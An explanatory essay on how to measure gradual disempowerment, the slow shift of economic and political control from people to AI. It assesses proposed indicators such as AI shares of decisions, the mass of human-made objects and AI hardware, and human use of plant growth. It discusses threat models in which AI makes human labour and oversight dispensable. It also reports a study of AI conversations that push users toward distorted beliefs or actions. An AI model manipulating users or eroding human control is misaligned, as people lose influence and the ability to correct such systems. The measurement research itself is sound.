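# Measuring the Gradual Transfer of Economic and Physical Control to Machines

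## What the indicators are meant to detect

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the term and contrasted the idea with the older picture in AI safety research, in which AI systems seize power abruptly. Because a slow loss has no single moment of takeover, people have to rely on indicators to tell whether it has begun. Indicators are numbers that people track over time in the hope of learning about something they cannot measure directly.

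Researchers already measure several possible indicators, including the number of industrial robots and AI chips, the electricity that data centres use and the total weight of everything people have built. Even with accurate data, a measure is only useful here if it would change as control shifted from people to machines. Whether it would depends on what exactly people stand to lose.

### Why institutions need people

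Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve human interests to the extent that they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, since citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy. A less visible part is that institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses its revenue, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. This second pressure works even in countries where elections have little influence.

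AI could end firms' and governments' dependence on the public. If machines do the work, the state taxes the owners of those machines instead of wage earners, and automated systems take over policing and defence, neither firms nor governments lose much by neglecting the public. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each replacement can make sense by itself when the machine is cheaper or better, and a firm or state that holds back risks losing to a rival that does not. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, says more bluntly that companies and governments pursue goals such as quarterly profits or national security, and that for now the best ways to reach those goals use humans.

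The taxpayer part of the argument has a rough precedent. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), compares a future AI-funded state with today's rentier states, which live on oil income and so have less reason to look after their people. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but most Saudis and Omanis are not poor, though they have little say in who governs them. This arguably makes the comparison more useful, since it shows that people can live comfortably without having political influence.

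*AI and the Economy* (2026) recounts the usual history of earlier machinery, in which industrialisation displaced artisans and mechanisation cut the demand for farm labour, but total employment grew over the long run because higher productivity lowered costs and created new industries that needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it can substitute for human thinking across a very wide range of tasks, including the new tasks that growth creates. A displaced weaver could move to work that looms could not do, but this adjustment fails if no such work is left. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over whether people will keep some valuable skill that machines lack, which would let them keep some bargaining power.

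*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes gradual scenarios, including this forecast, for assuming that technological progress in AI continues uninterrupted. Measurement does not need that assumption. A good indicator could stall or fall, and a long stall would count against the forecast.

### Losing a share and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment and apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may keep improving. They might be richer than ever in an economy they no longer direct, or vote in elections that no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to secure what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or the state stops protecting them.

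The share of output that people direct can fall while the amount they direct rises, so a percentage alone can reveal a relative loss but not an absolute one. Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units that an economy produces. If output grows tenfold and their share falls to 20 percent, they direct 200 units, more than twice as much as before. If their share instead falls to 5 percent, they direct only 50 units, which is both a relative and an absolute loss. The amount rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

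Matthew Barnett questioned whether a relative loss of power is bad, in a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post where Kulveit (2025) announced *Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power because of the industrial revolution, and few people regard that as a misfortune. The challenge is fair, but the aristocrats lost their influence to other humans, who mostly still needed one another as workers and soldiers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence, and treats which kinds of influence matter as partly a value judgement. It calls disempowerment permanent only when people have lost realistic means of regaining their influence. Measuring the present state of the world cannot establish that by itself, since a share that has fallen to 20 percent may or may not recover.

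### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

The paper's section on monitoring proposes metrics for each of the three systems. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring an AI share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), separate from the labour share of national income, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. A separate category is useful because the capital share can rise with no AI involved, for example when rents rise. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of AI spending without human supervision, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that still centre on people.

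The proposed cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. The proposed political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can still understand the law, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services. They also include how far traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

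None of these proposals comes with a finished method. It is unclear, for example, what makes a corporate decision "major", or who made the decision if an AI system drafts a plan and a director signs it after two minutes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that many of these systems have no external reference points against which to measure how well they serve human interests. A thermometer can be checked against melting ice, but an economist judging whether an economy serves people has to rely on prices, purchases, opinion polls and votes, and an economy full of persuasive AI could alter all of them.

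The gap remained in mid-2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the research priorities from the 2025 paper, including finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It warns that human authority may decline too subtly for anyone to notice until it is gone, and suggests that long-running studies and time-series methods might detect the trend earlier once the concept is clearer.

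### The trouble with counting adoption

Most available numbers measure adoption, meaning how widely and heavily people use AI. For example, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) assembles recent figures on AI investment, firms' use of AI, robots, the energy demand of computing and shifts in the labour market, and presents them as evidence that economic action is spreading from humans to software agents and machines. These figures do not show who is in charge of that activity.

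*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish between empowering and disempowering uses of AI. For example, it argues, if everyone lets AI write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many would say that the AI is doing valuable work for them.

Two hypothetical organisations now have AI write all of their software. One is a small charity that could never afford programmers. Its staff cannot read the code, but they can describe what they want, check whether they got it, and go back to paper if they must. The other is a bank where the last engineers who understood the payment system have retired. When the system does something odd, the bank can only ask the AI to explain. The share of AI-written code is 100 percent in both places, even though the charity has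 gained abilities and the bank has lost control of a system it cannot do without.

We can also state the objection in terms of probability. An observation favors one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose the share of AI-written code has a 95 percent chance of rising if people are losing control, and the same chance if they are gaining power from a useful tool. A rise then leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, however precisely we measure the share.

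The share of decisions that AI makes is ambiguous in the same way, even though it sounds closer to a measure of control. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has found that statistical prediction outperforms human judgement in some domains, and argues that people should hand over more decisions to gain those benefits. Collins also sees an endpoint where competition pushes humans out of decision-making completely. A rising AI share of decisions would be consistent with both sensible early delegation and that endpoint.

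As remedies, the LessWrong post suggests interviewing the people behind the adoption figures or using formal measures of how much a person can influence what happens. Researchers could also ask whether people can still predict what a system will do, since even a system that could do anything would give people no power if they couldn't tell what each command would do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has power over the result, whereas prompting a current image generator is more like curation. To test for rubber-stamping, researchers could send human overseers cases they should flag and count how many they let through. One reply to the post cautions that such tests concentrate on failures that are easy to stage and miss institutional ones, such as an overseer who spots the problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

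The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for signs that a user was drifting towards false beliefs, values not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Anthropic's summary of the work, *disempowerment patterns*, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, potentially disempowering exchanges got higher ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or on the AI's wording, which some of them regretted. Self-reports taken at the moment of use may therefore suggest the opposite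 of what is happening.

The study tries to separate harmful use from helpful use, which adoption figures do not. But it looks at individuals, and it filters out coding help and other purely technical exchanges. That is reasonable for studying a person's beliefs and values, but in the bank's case it would exclude all the exchanges that matter. A citizen might also have accurate beliefs about a government that no longer needs her and still be unable to do anything about it.

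### Terms for comparing the cases

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "machine", which has three useful senses. The wide sense covers all powered equipment, the middle sense covers computing equipment, and the narrow sense covers AI systems and the hardware that runs them. In a warehouse, a forklift is a machine only in the wide sense. The server that stores the stock list also counts in the middle sense, and an AI system that decides which worker fetches which box counts in all three. An indicator that counts machines in the wide sense can therefore rise for decades even if none of those machines use AI.

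An indicator may measure how much machines do (use), who can change what they do (control) or who gains from it (benefit). If a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, the number of applications the system handles measures use. Whoever can rewrite its rules or reverse a refusal has control, and borrowers, shareholders or both may benefit. Most of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues list measure use. The fraction of corporate decisions made by AI comes nearer to measuring control, and the division of wealth between industries gives some indication of benefit.

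A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow is an amount per period. The robots in factories on 31 December are a stock, and the robots that firms bought during the year are a flow. Purchases can fall while the stock keeps growing, as long as firms buy more robots than they scrap.

The size of a share depends on its denominator, the total it is measured against. For example, if data centres use 5 percent of all electricity, and electricity supplies 20 percent of all energy, then the electricity data centres use is 1 percent of all energy.

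### Four questions for every case

1. What counts as a machine? An indicator built on the wide sense mixes AI with pumps and lorries, and its movements may have nothing to do with AI. One built on the narrow sense avoids that, but usually has only a few years of data behind it.

2. What is the total? A machine share can rise because machines do more or because people do less, and a change of denominator can make the same machines look dominant or trivial. Some indicators have no natural total at all. Nobody has a list of all the decisions that companies make in a year.

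3. Would the number rise just as much if people gained power from the machines? If so, it needs a companion that would come out differently in the two situations. Finding one is harder than it sounds. A count of how often people overrule an AI system looks promising, but a low count may mean that they cannot overrule it or that it seldom gives them reason to.

4. How would the number have moved during past mechanisation? When tractors replaced horses and farmhands, the machine share of field work in rich countries went from almost nothing to almost everything. Anyone reading that share as a gauge of human influence would have reported a collapse, in a century when the vote spread to more people than ever before. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI is different from a tractor, and they may be right. The indicator then has to register the difference.

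## The mass of human-made objects compared with the mass of living things

Anthropogenic mass is the mass of solid, inanimate objects that people have made and still use, from motorways to mobile phones. In 1900 it equalled about 3 percent of the mass of all living things. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that the two masses were equal by about 2020, at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes each. The record covers the whole planet over more than a century, and some writers now cite it as evidence that machines are overtaking life on Earth.

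### Weighing the human-made world

Nobody can put a city on a scale, so the estimate relies on material flow accounting, which is bookkeeping in tonnes. Statisticians record how much gravel, ore, wood and other material economies extract and trade. Material that has gone into use and has not come out again must still be there:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + material entering use − material leaving use

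An economy that puts 100 tonnes of concrete into new buildings and demolishes 30 tonnes of old ones adds 70 tonnes to its stock. The inflow is much easier to observe than the outflow. Most studies of these stocks compile figures on extraction, trade and consumption, then calculate the outflow by making the accounts balance, as Matitia (2022) explains in *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, a master's thesis at McGill University. The results therefore depend partly on how long researchers assume a house or a road lasts.

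Elhacham and colleagues took their yearly figures from an existing global series that covers more than 98 percent of the materials people use, by mass. The series starts with a stock of zero in 1820, which leaves out every older building but makes little difference. The stock reaches about 35 billion tonnes by 1900. The series ends in 2015, and the team assumed that the stock then kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, so the 2020 crossover was a short projection rather than an observation.

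The accounts also need rules for what to count and how to classify it. People, cattle and wheat are alive, so they count as biomass, even though people grow wheat for their own use. Timber in a roof counts as human-made. Abandoned buildings and anything demolished count as waste. The accounts exclude soil that miners dig up and push aside, because nobody intends to use it.

Matitia checked the top-down total with a bottom-up estimate. She multiplied inventories of houses, roads, vehicles, machines and other items by the typical amount of material in each. Her 23 classes added up to 66 percent of the top-down total, give or take 33 percentage points, and the two methods agreed within their uncertainty for six of nine materials. These results support the total's order of magnitude, but little beyond that.

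### Weighing the living world

Plants make up about 90 percent of living mass. Elhacham and colleagues estimated that plants contained about 450 billion tonnes of carbon in 2010, based on the average of seven global maps built from forest inventories or satellite data. They estimated the change since 1990 by combining inventories and satellite measurements with 15 computer models of vegetation, and used the models alone for earlier decades. They held the mass of bacteria, fungi, animals and other non-plant life constant because they lacked better data.

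The team multiplied the mass of carbon by 2.25 to get dry weight, because carbon is only part of a dried plant. This brings all life to about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or roughly 2.2 trillion including the water in living tissue.

The study used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the crossover year. The simulation drew a random value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range, found the year in which the two curves crossed, and repeated this 10,000 times. The result was 2020 ± 6 years (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the crossing fell between 2014 and 2026.

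A rough calculation gives the same margin. The uncertainty is 16 percent for biomass and 6 percent for human-made mass, which combine to about 17 percent, or 190 billion tonnes. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the mass of forests. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes of objects a year, so a 190-billion-tonne error would move the crossing date by about six years.

The 30 billion tonnes of human-made objects produced each year average out, for each person on Earth, to more than their body weight every week. Human-made mass has doubled about every 20 years over the past century, while living mass has barely changed in comparison.

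### How definitions move the crossover

The simulation accounts for measurement errors but not for the choice of what to measure. Elhacham and colleagues calculated the date under several other definitions, some of them in the study's supplement, and the choice of definition changes the date by far more than the six-year margin.

| What is on the scale | Crossover year |
|---|---|
| Objects in use, against dry biomass | 2020 ± 6 |
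| Objects in use plus waste since 1900, against dry biomass | 2013 ± 5 |
| Objects in use, against wet biomass | 2037 ± 10 |
| Objects in use plus waste, against wet biomass | 2031 ± 9 |
| Crops and farm trees moved to the human side (dry) | 2014 |
| Carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, included (dry) | 1996 |
| Earthworks, dredged sediment and mining waste, included (dry) | 1975 |

The crossing dates span 62 years only because the definitions differ, and none of the definitions is wrong. Dry weight is a sensible basis for comparing a tree with a bridge, but living trees contain water, so someone who wanted to place the crossing well in the future could defend using wet weight. Counting humans or livestock with human-made objects instead of living things does not change the dates, because they weigh so little: all of humanity makes up about 0.01 percent of living mass.

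### An estimate nearly thirty times larger

In *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* (2017), the geologists Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues estimated that the technosphere weighs about 30 trillion tonnes. The technosphere is the whole of human technology regarded as a layer of the Earth, like the atmosphere or the biosphere. They multiplied the area of each kind of altered land by the thickness and density of the altered layer. For example, urban areas cover 3.7 million square kilometres, which gives a mass of 11.1 trillion tonnes with an assumed thickness of two metres and a density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre.

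That entry alone is ten times Elhacham and colleagues' entire total, and it includes the reworked ground beneath cities as well as the cities themselves. Pasture (5 trillion tonnes), cropland (3.8 trillion) and sea floor that trawlers have scraped (2.25 trillion) together make up more than a third of the list's total. Rural roads and railways make up just over 1 percent.

Zalasiewicz and colleagues call their numbers highly preliminary, and the assumed thickness of each layer is clearly the weak point. If the urban layer averaged one metre instead of two, the total would fall by 5.5 trillion tonnes, which is five times the mass of all the objects in use. Still, their estimate includes the ground that people have moved and ploughed. This is the main way people have altered the planet, and accounts that record only finished objects miss most of it. The estimate does not help to measure machines,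 though, because a ploughed field counts as technosphere whether oxen or a tractor pulled the plough.

### What the trillion tonnes consist of

Concrete and aggregates, such as the sand and gravel under roads and buildings, make up the largest part of anthropogenic mass. Bricks, asphalt, metals, wood, glass and plastic make up the rest. Because objects are counted by mass alone, a tonne of gravel counts as much as a tonne of computers.

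*Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) sorts the same mass by purpose. About half is buildings and a third is transport infrastructure, mostly roads. Movable objects, which include clothes and furniture as well as vehicles, ships and machinery, total about 17 billion tonnes, or 1.6 percent. Even if all of these were machinery, and we added the world's power stations with their dams (8.4 billion tonnes), machines, broadly defined, would make up only about 2.5 percent of the total.

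Computing equipment, the middle sense of "machine", belongs to a category for storing, processing and displaying information, which weighs about 1 billion tonnes, or 0.1 percent of the total. The category is broader than computers, since words on paper also store information. Galbraith and colleagues warn that most of their categories could be off by more than a factor of three, but computers would make up a significant share of the total only if the error were far larger than that.

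### The weight of the world's AI

No one appears to have published the mass of AI hardware, but we can estimate it roughly. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026, put the computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, meaning the power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. For the weight, we can use Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a large AI system that holds 72 graphics chips in one cabinet, according to Nvidia, and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar. That is about 19 kilograms per chip, including the chip's share of the cooling, cables and frame.

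If each H100-equivalent were one chip of that weight, the world's AI servers would weigh about 280,000 tonnes. This is one four-millionth of anthropogenic mass, and about a seventh of the mass of the world's aircraft. According to Galbraith and colleagues, anthropogenic mass grows by 110 million tonnes a day, so it increases by the weight of all AI servers in less than four minutes.

The weak step in this estimate is treating each H100 equivalent as one chip. Older chips are less powerful, so it takes more of them to make one equivalent. In Epoch AI's production data, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips amount to only 46,554 equivalents. If the whole stock were A100s, it would contain about 48 million chips and weigh some 900,000 tonnes. Newer chips would lower the estimate. The mass can also be estimated from electricity demand. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,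 Epoch AI finds* reports that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts. At 120 kilowatts per cabinet, that is about 83,000 cabinets, weighing about 110,000 tonnes.

The servers therefore weigh between 100,000 and a million tonnes, which is less than a millionth of all human-made mass even at the top of the range. This estimate leaves out growth in the stock since January and the data centre buildings, which are much heavier than the servers, but neither omission changes the conclusion. If the buildings weighed a hundred times as much as the servers, they would add less than 0.003 percent. The mass of the servers would have to grow more than 200,000-fold to match the 6 percent margin of error on human-made mass. This indicator would therefore show no detectable change even if AI took over every office job on Earth.

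### Haff's argument that nobody is in control

The weight of human-made objects may still matter as a sign that people are losing control of technology. Well before the current wave of AI, Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, argued that people had already lost control of the technosphere. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) described large-scale technology as following "quasi-autonomous dynamics", with rules that included a "rule of impotence", under which most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. *Technosphere*, his 2023 handbook entry, calls the system "effectively autonomous" rather than "quasi-autonomous".

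Haff's technosphere includes most of the world's people, along with armies, schools, corporations and legal treatises, all linked by flows of energy and information, so it is not the same thing as the trillion tonnes of objects. Nobody designed it as a whole, and it grew piecemeal as opportunities arose. It has run on a global scale for years although nobody understands how it works. Haff infers that it can behave in more ways than its supposed controllers know about or can regulate.

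Haff then applies rules that he believes hold for every system that consumes energy. A system persists only if its parts help to keep it going, and it acts on its parts to make them do so. People do this work for the technosphere because it provides them with food, wages and medical care, and because they would struggle to live outside it. Haff refers to the system's "purpose" but says the word implies neither consciousness nor intention. An office worker who drives to work on a road she did not plan, to earn money for fuel, is following what he calls the Rule of Performance.

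Even if nobody understands the whole technosphere, it does not follow that nobody controls it. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though none of them understood the whole industrial economy. Haff could reasonably answer that substitutes were available and that the phase-out did not affect the system's growth. But he would then be making a narrower claim, that people can steer the technosphere as long as they do not try to shrink it.

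Galbraith and colleagues defined the technosphere differently partly to avoid this problem. They leave people and institutions out of it, so that human agency remains separate from the objects, and they cite earlier criticism of Haff on this point by Jonathan Donges and colleagues. They do agree with him that the growth feeds on itself, because excavators and roads make it easier to build more excavators and roads. In their equation the mass *T* grows each year by a fixed fraction *c* of itself:

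d*T*/d*t* = *c* × *T*

A curve of this form with *c* at 3.6 percent a year fits the record since 1900 quite well. But *c* depends on politics, skills, resources and the supply of labour, and could fall to zero if people chose to build less, so self-reinforcing growth, they write, does not imply autonomy.

A second equation in the same paper, more directly relevant to AI, sets the output of any activity proportional to the human time spent on it multiplied by the mass of equipment that helps. With no human time, output is zero however much equipment there is. Galbraith and colleagues offer this as a simplification of the present world, and they mention that general-purpose robots would not fit easily into any of their categories. If machines could mine, build and repair without people, the equation would no longer hold, and Haff's system would no longer need its human parts. In Haff's account,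 the technosphere provides for people because it runs on their work. Kulveit and colleagues give a similar reason for why institutions look after citizens. Turner (2025) warns in *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere* that AI could make the technosphere more autonomous.

Haff's argument is about energy and feedback, so it does not depend on the mass of human-made objects. These objects also may not form a single system. *Does the technosphere exist?* (technosphere.blog, 2025) suggests that the better comparison may be the cryosphere, the Earth's snow and ice, which exists as material but does not form a connected whole as the biosphere does. Adding up the mass of human-made objects does not show that they are connected.

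### Machines as a rival form of life

Krisztián Schäffer, who credits the AI model Claude as co-author, uses the mass figures more directly in the TechnoBiota argument. Schäffer and Claude propose that all machines, buildings and software are a new domain of life, and their main evidence that it is winning is that its mass has passed that of carbon-based life. They compare today's machines to viruses, which cannot reproduce alone but still evolve. Engineers copy and alter the designs that work, and markets eliminate the rest. Machines depend on people for this process, but human-level AI could end that dependence even if it never improved any further.

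Comparing 1.1 trillion tonnes of human-made objects, perhaps 1.2 trillion by now, with the 450 billion tonnes of carbon in living things makes technology look more than twice as heavy as life. This is partly because the units differ, since the second figure counts only carbon. The dry weight of living things is about a trillion tonnes, nearly the same as the mass of the objects.

They also write that carbon-based life is shrinking while technology grows. People have roughly halved the mass of plants, but this happened over the thousands of years since farming began, and Elhacham and colleagues found almost no trend in total biomass in recent years. Human-made mass comes from rock and minerals, which are vastly more abundant than living matter, and not from living matter itself. Technology and wild plants compete for land, as Schäffer and Claude point out, but tonnes are a poor measure of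 this competition, since a thinly built suburb can displace as much forest as a dense city centre.

Galbraith and colleagues report a fact that better supports the view that human-made objects compete with people. The mass of termite mounds stays roughly proportional to the mass of termites, because a mound does not help to build more mounds. Human-made mass has grown much faster than the human population, from 18 to 140 tonnes per person in about a century, which sets it apart from anything other animals build. But the 140 tonnes are mostly housing and roads, which are unlikely competitors to the people who use them.

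Schäffer and Claude also sketch several futures. In one, people successfully "garden" a technology that keeps growing. In another, they live in comfort but gradually lose their leverage. In a third, AI no longer needs much human help to improve machines. Human-made mass could rise in all three, so their mass figures cannot show which one is happening.

Elhacham and colleagues make a more modest claim than the group that uses the same trillion tonnes to warn that people are losing their power. They call their comparison a "symbolic" characterisation of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which people are the main force changing the Earth, and present it as part of the study of human dominance. Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*, which publicises the work of the team's institute, calls it a "big-picture snapshot".

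### Applying the four questions

Machines, even broadly defined, make up almost none of the total mass of human-made objects, and AI hardware is too small a part to notice. Biomass is a reference point, not a total that people and machines divide between them, so the ratio could fall because a government planted forests, with no change in who controls anything. An older measure, human appropriation of plant growth, is at least a share of a total.

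Human-made mass would rise just as fast if people were gaining power. A country that builds hospitals, sewers and homes for families in slums adds a huge amount of concrete, and most of its citizens end up with more control over their lives. Growth in human-made mass peaked at over 5 percent a year just after the Second World War, when rich countries were building homes and roads for a broad middle class. Anyone who treated that growth as a sign of people losing control would have been most worried in those years.

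Sorting human-made mass by purpose might provide a second indicator. Today Galbraith and colleagues can trace nearly all of this mass to something people want, such as shelter or transport. If a growing share of new construction served only other machines, for example power plants for data centres that ran factories for more data centres, the data would begin to show that the economy was building less for people. The data are not yet good enough for this. The estimated mass of industrial and agricultural buildings, about 127 billion tonnes, could be wrong by at least a factor of two, and the accounts record a power plant that supplies a data centre in the same way whether the data centre runs a hospital's records or a factory without people.

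## The human share of plant growth

Plants on land add roughly 60 billion tonnes of carbon to their tissues every year. Almost every land animal, fungus and microbe lives on this growth. People take part of it as food, timber and animal feed, and prevent some of it by clearing forests and degrading soil. Ecologists call the total taken and prevented the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). HANPP is one group's share of a flow that others also depend on, unlike the ratio of human-made mass to living mass. The way ecologists built it can inform measures of how much of a resource machines take from people.

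Net primary production is the carbon that plants capture through photosynthesis minus what they burn to stay alive. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, a review of the field, define HANPP as the gap between what natural vegetation would produce if nobody used the land and what remains in ecosystems after harvest:

HANPP = potential growth − growth remaining after harvest

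The same quantity also has two parts:

HANPP = harvest + growth lost through land use

Suppose a hectare of forest would produce plant growth containing 10 tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer clears it and sows wheat, which produces 7 tonnes. The harvest removes or kills 6 tonnes, counting straw and roots, and leaves 1 tonne for mice, insects and soil life. HANPP is then 9 tonnes: the 6 tonnes harvested plus the 3 tonnes of growth lost by replacing forest with wheat. The lost growth can be negative, because an irrigated and fertilised field sometimes outgrows the vegetation it replaced.

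### From 3 to 39 percent in a single paper

The ecologist Peter Vitousek and three colleagues made the idea famous in 1986. They offered three definitions of what people take, and Haberl and colleagues' review lists the results:

| What counts as taken | Billion tonnes of carbon a year | Share of potential growth on land |
|---|---|---|
| Only what people and their livestock consume | 2.6 | 3% |
| Also everything that grows on cropland and tree plantations, logging waste, and losses to land clearing and fires | 20.3 | 27% |
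| Also growth lost through land conversion, such as desertification | 29.5 | 39% |

An estimate from 1973 had already put the share at about 3 percent, and it worried hardly anyone. The two larger numbers started a long debate, though all three describe the same planet under different definitions of the human share. Each definition is odd in some way. The narrowest ignores the forest that was cleared to grow wheat, and the middle one counts weeds in a field as taken by humans even if rabbits eat them.

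The paper's 40 percent figure measures people's use of plant growth on land in a broad sense that includes damage. It counts growth that no longer happens because people have turned grassland into desert. In one of many popular accounts of the paper, the environmental writer Donella Meadows wrote that people "now control 40 percent" of plant growth on land (Meadows 1991), but people do not control the growth that was lost.

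### A doubling in the twentieth century

Haberl, Erb and colleagues, in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production* (2007), estimated that humans appropriated 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000, or 24 percent of potential plant growth. They combined a vegetation model with land-use maps and with farming and forestry statistics. Of every 100 tonnes that wild vegetation would have produced, about 10 never grew, people harvested or destroyed about 14, and 76 remained. Scientific American reported regional shares from 11 percent in central Asia to 63 percent in southern Asia.

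*Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) found that HANPP rose from 6.9 billion tonnes in 1910 to 14.8 billion in 2005, or from 13 to 25 percent of potential plant growth. Over the same period, the population grew almost fourfold and economic output more than seventeenfold.

The main reason for the gap is that farmers got better yields. In 1910, crops grew 49 percent less than wild vegetation would have on the same land, and people harvested 41 percent of that potential growth. By 2005 the loss had shrunk to 21 percent and the harvest had risen to 69 percent. Fertiliser, irrigation and new crop varieties let people harvest two-thirds more from land of the same natural productivity, while the human share of its potential growth, which counts both the loss and the harvest, was 90 percent in both years.

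Machines also slowed the rise. Tractors replaced draft animals, and Krausmann and colleagues note that feeding those animals took 15 to 20 percent of Austria's farmland and harvested plant matter before 1950. Coal and oil similarly replaced firewood. This earlier transfer of physical work to machines therefore made the indicator lower than it would otherwise have been.

Austria's long record fits even less well with reading HANPP as a measure of power over land. The human share of above-ground plant growth there fell from about 60 percent in 1830 to about 50 percent in 1995 because farming improved, even as the population doubled and the harvest grew by about 70 percent. The share also fell in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, from 22 to 16 percent after 1990, but because the communist farming system collapsed.

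These histories also refuted an early argument by some economists and environmentalists that the economy could not get several times bigger because people already took 40 percent of plant growth. Krausmann and colleagues projected that HANPP would reach only 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past efficiency gains continued, but 44 percent if countries also grew very large amounts of plants for energy.

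### Recent figures that do not form a trend

The latest detailed dataset, *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025), puts HANPP at 11.7 billion tonnes in 2020, or 19 percent of potential growth. It uses a different vegetation model and a lower estimate of how much cattle eat, among other changes, so the difference from the earlier figure of 25 percent does not show that the human share has fallen.

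In their data, the world's crops overall now grow about 10 percent more than natural vegetation would on the same land, mostly because of Asia. The harvest equals 78 percent of that potential natural growth, but the extra growth offsets part of it, so HANPP on cropland is 68 percent. Built-up land accounts for only about 6 percent of global HANPP, although buildings and roads make up most of anthropogenic mass.

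A higher figure comes from research on planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits for human pressure on the Earth. The Arcadia Foundation's page on the *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives HANPP as 30 percent, against a boundary of 10 percent and a high-risk line of 20 percent. This figure has a different denominator. According to The Field Company's *Planetary Boundaries Explained*, it is a share of plant growth in the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, rather than of what would grow in today's climate. Plotting the 25, 19 and 30 percent figures on one graph would therefore falsely show a fall and a sharp recovery.

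### A baseline nobody can observe

Most of the vegetation that potential growth describes does not exist, so researchers can test their models only where people have left the land alone. For the year 2000, estimates from the models that Matej and colleagues compare range from about 60 to 78 billion tonnes.

The baseline also moves, because carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels makes plants grow faster. In one widely used model, potential growth rose by 15 percent between 1910 and 2005. On Krausmann and colleagues' graph, actual plant growth in 2005, before harvest, looks slightly higher than potential growth in 1910, as noted on the website Reducing Suffering. Satellite-based estimates, unlike the models, show almost no change in global plant growth from 1982 to 2009. Haberl and colleagues' review does not resolve this conflict.

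Rojstaczer, Sterling and Moore (2001), in *Human Appropriation of Photosynthesis Products*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation and concluded that people take between 10 and 55 percent of plant growth, a range too wide to tell whether a crisis is near. Erb (2009), who helped to produce many of the other estimates, replied that the study had not used all the available data and had seriously exaggerated the uncertainty. The 2014 review correctly says that published figures differ mainly because of definitions, but that cannot explain this range, since Rojstaczer and colleagues used only the middle definition from 1986.

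Krausmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with low and high assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, and HANPP still grew by 99 to 129 percent over the century. An error that affects every year in the same way mostly cancels out of the trend, so I would trust the doubling more than the 25 percent.

### Taking growth and doing harm

Critics also object that the amount of plant growth people take is a poor measure of environmental damage. Fertiliser raises yields and so lowers the growth lost through land use, even when it pollutes rivers and groundwater. A tonne of oil palm also counts the same as a tonne of rainforest. Haberl and colleagues accept in their review that HANPP misses such harm and needs to be used with other indicators. The geographer Vaclav Smil treated the variety of definitions as a reason to reject the concept. Haberl and colleagues reply that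 researchers can choose the definition that suits their purpose, provided they state which one they used.

The main argument for linking the human share to harm is the species–energy hypothesis, which holds that an ecosystem with less food energy supports fewer species. A few studies have found more species where more growth remains after harvest. A direct test would compare the species a place has lost with the growth people have taken, but nobody knows how many species most places would have had without people, just as critics say the baseline for plant growth is missing.

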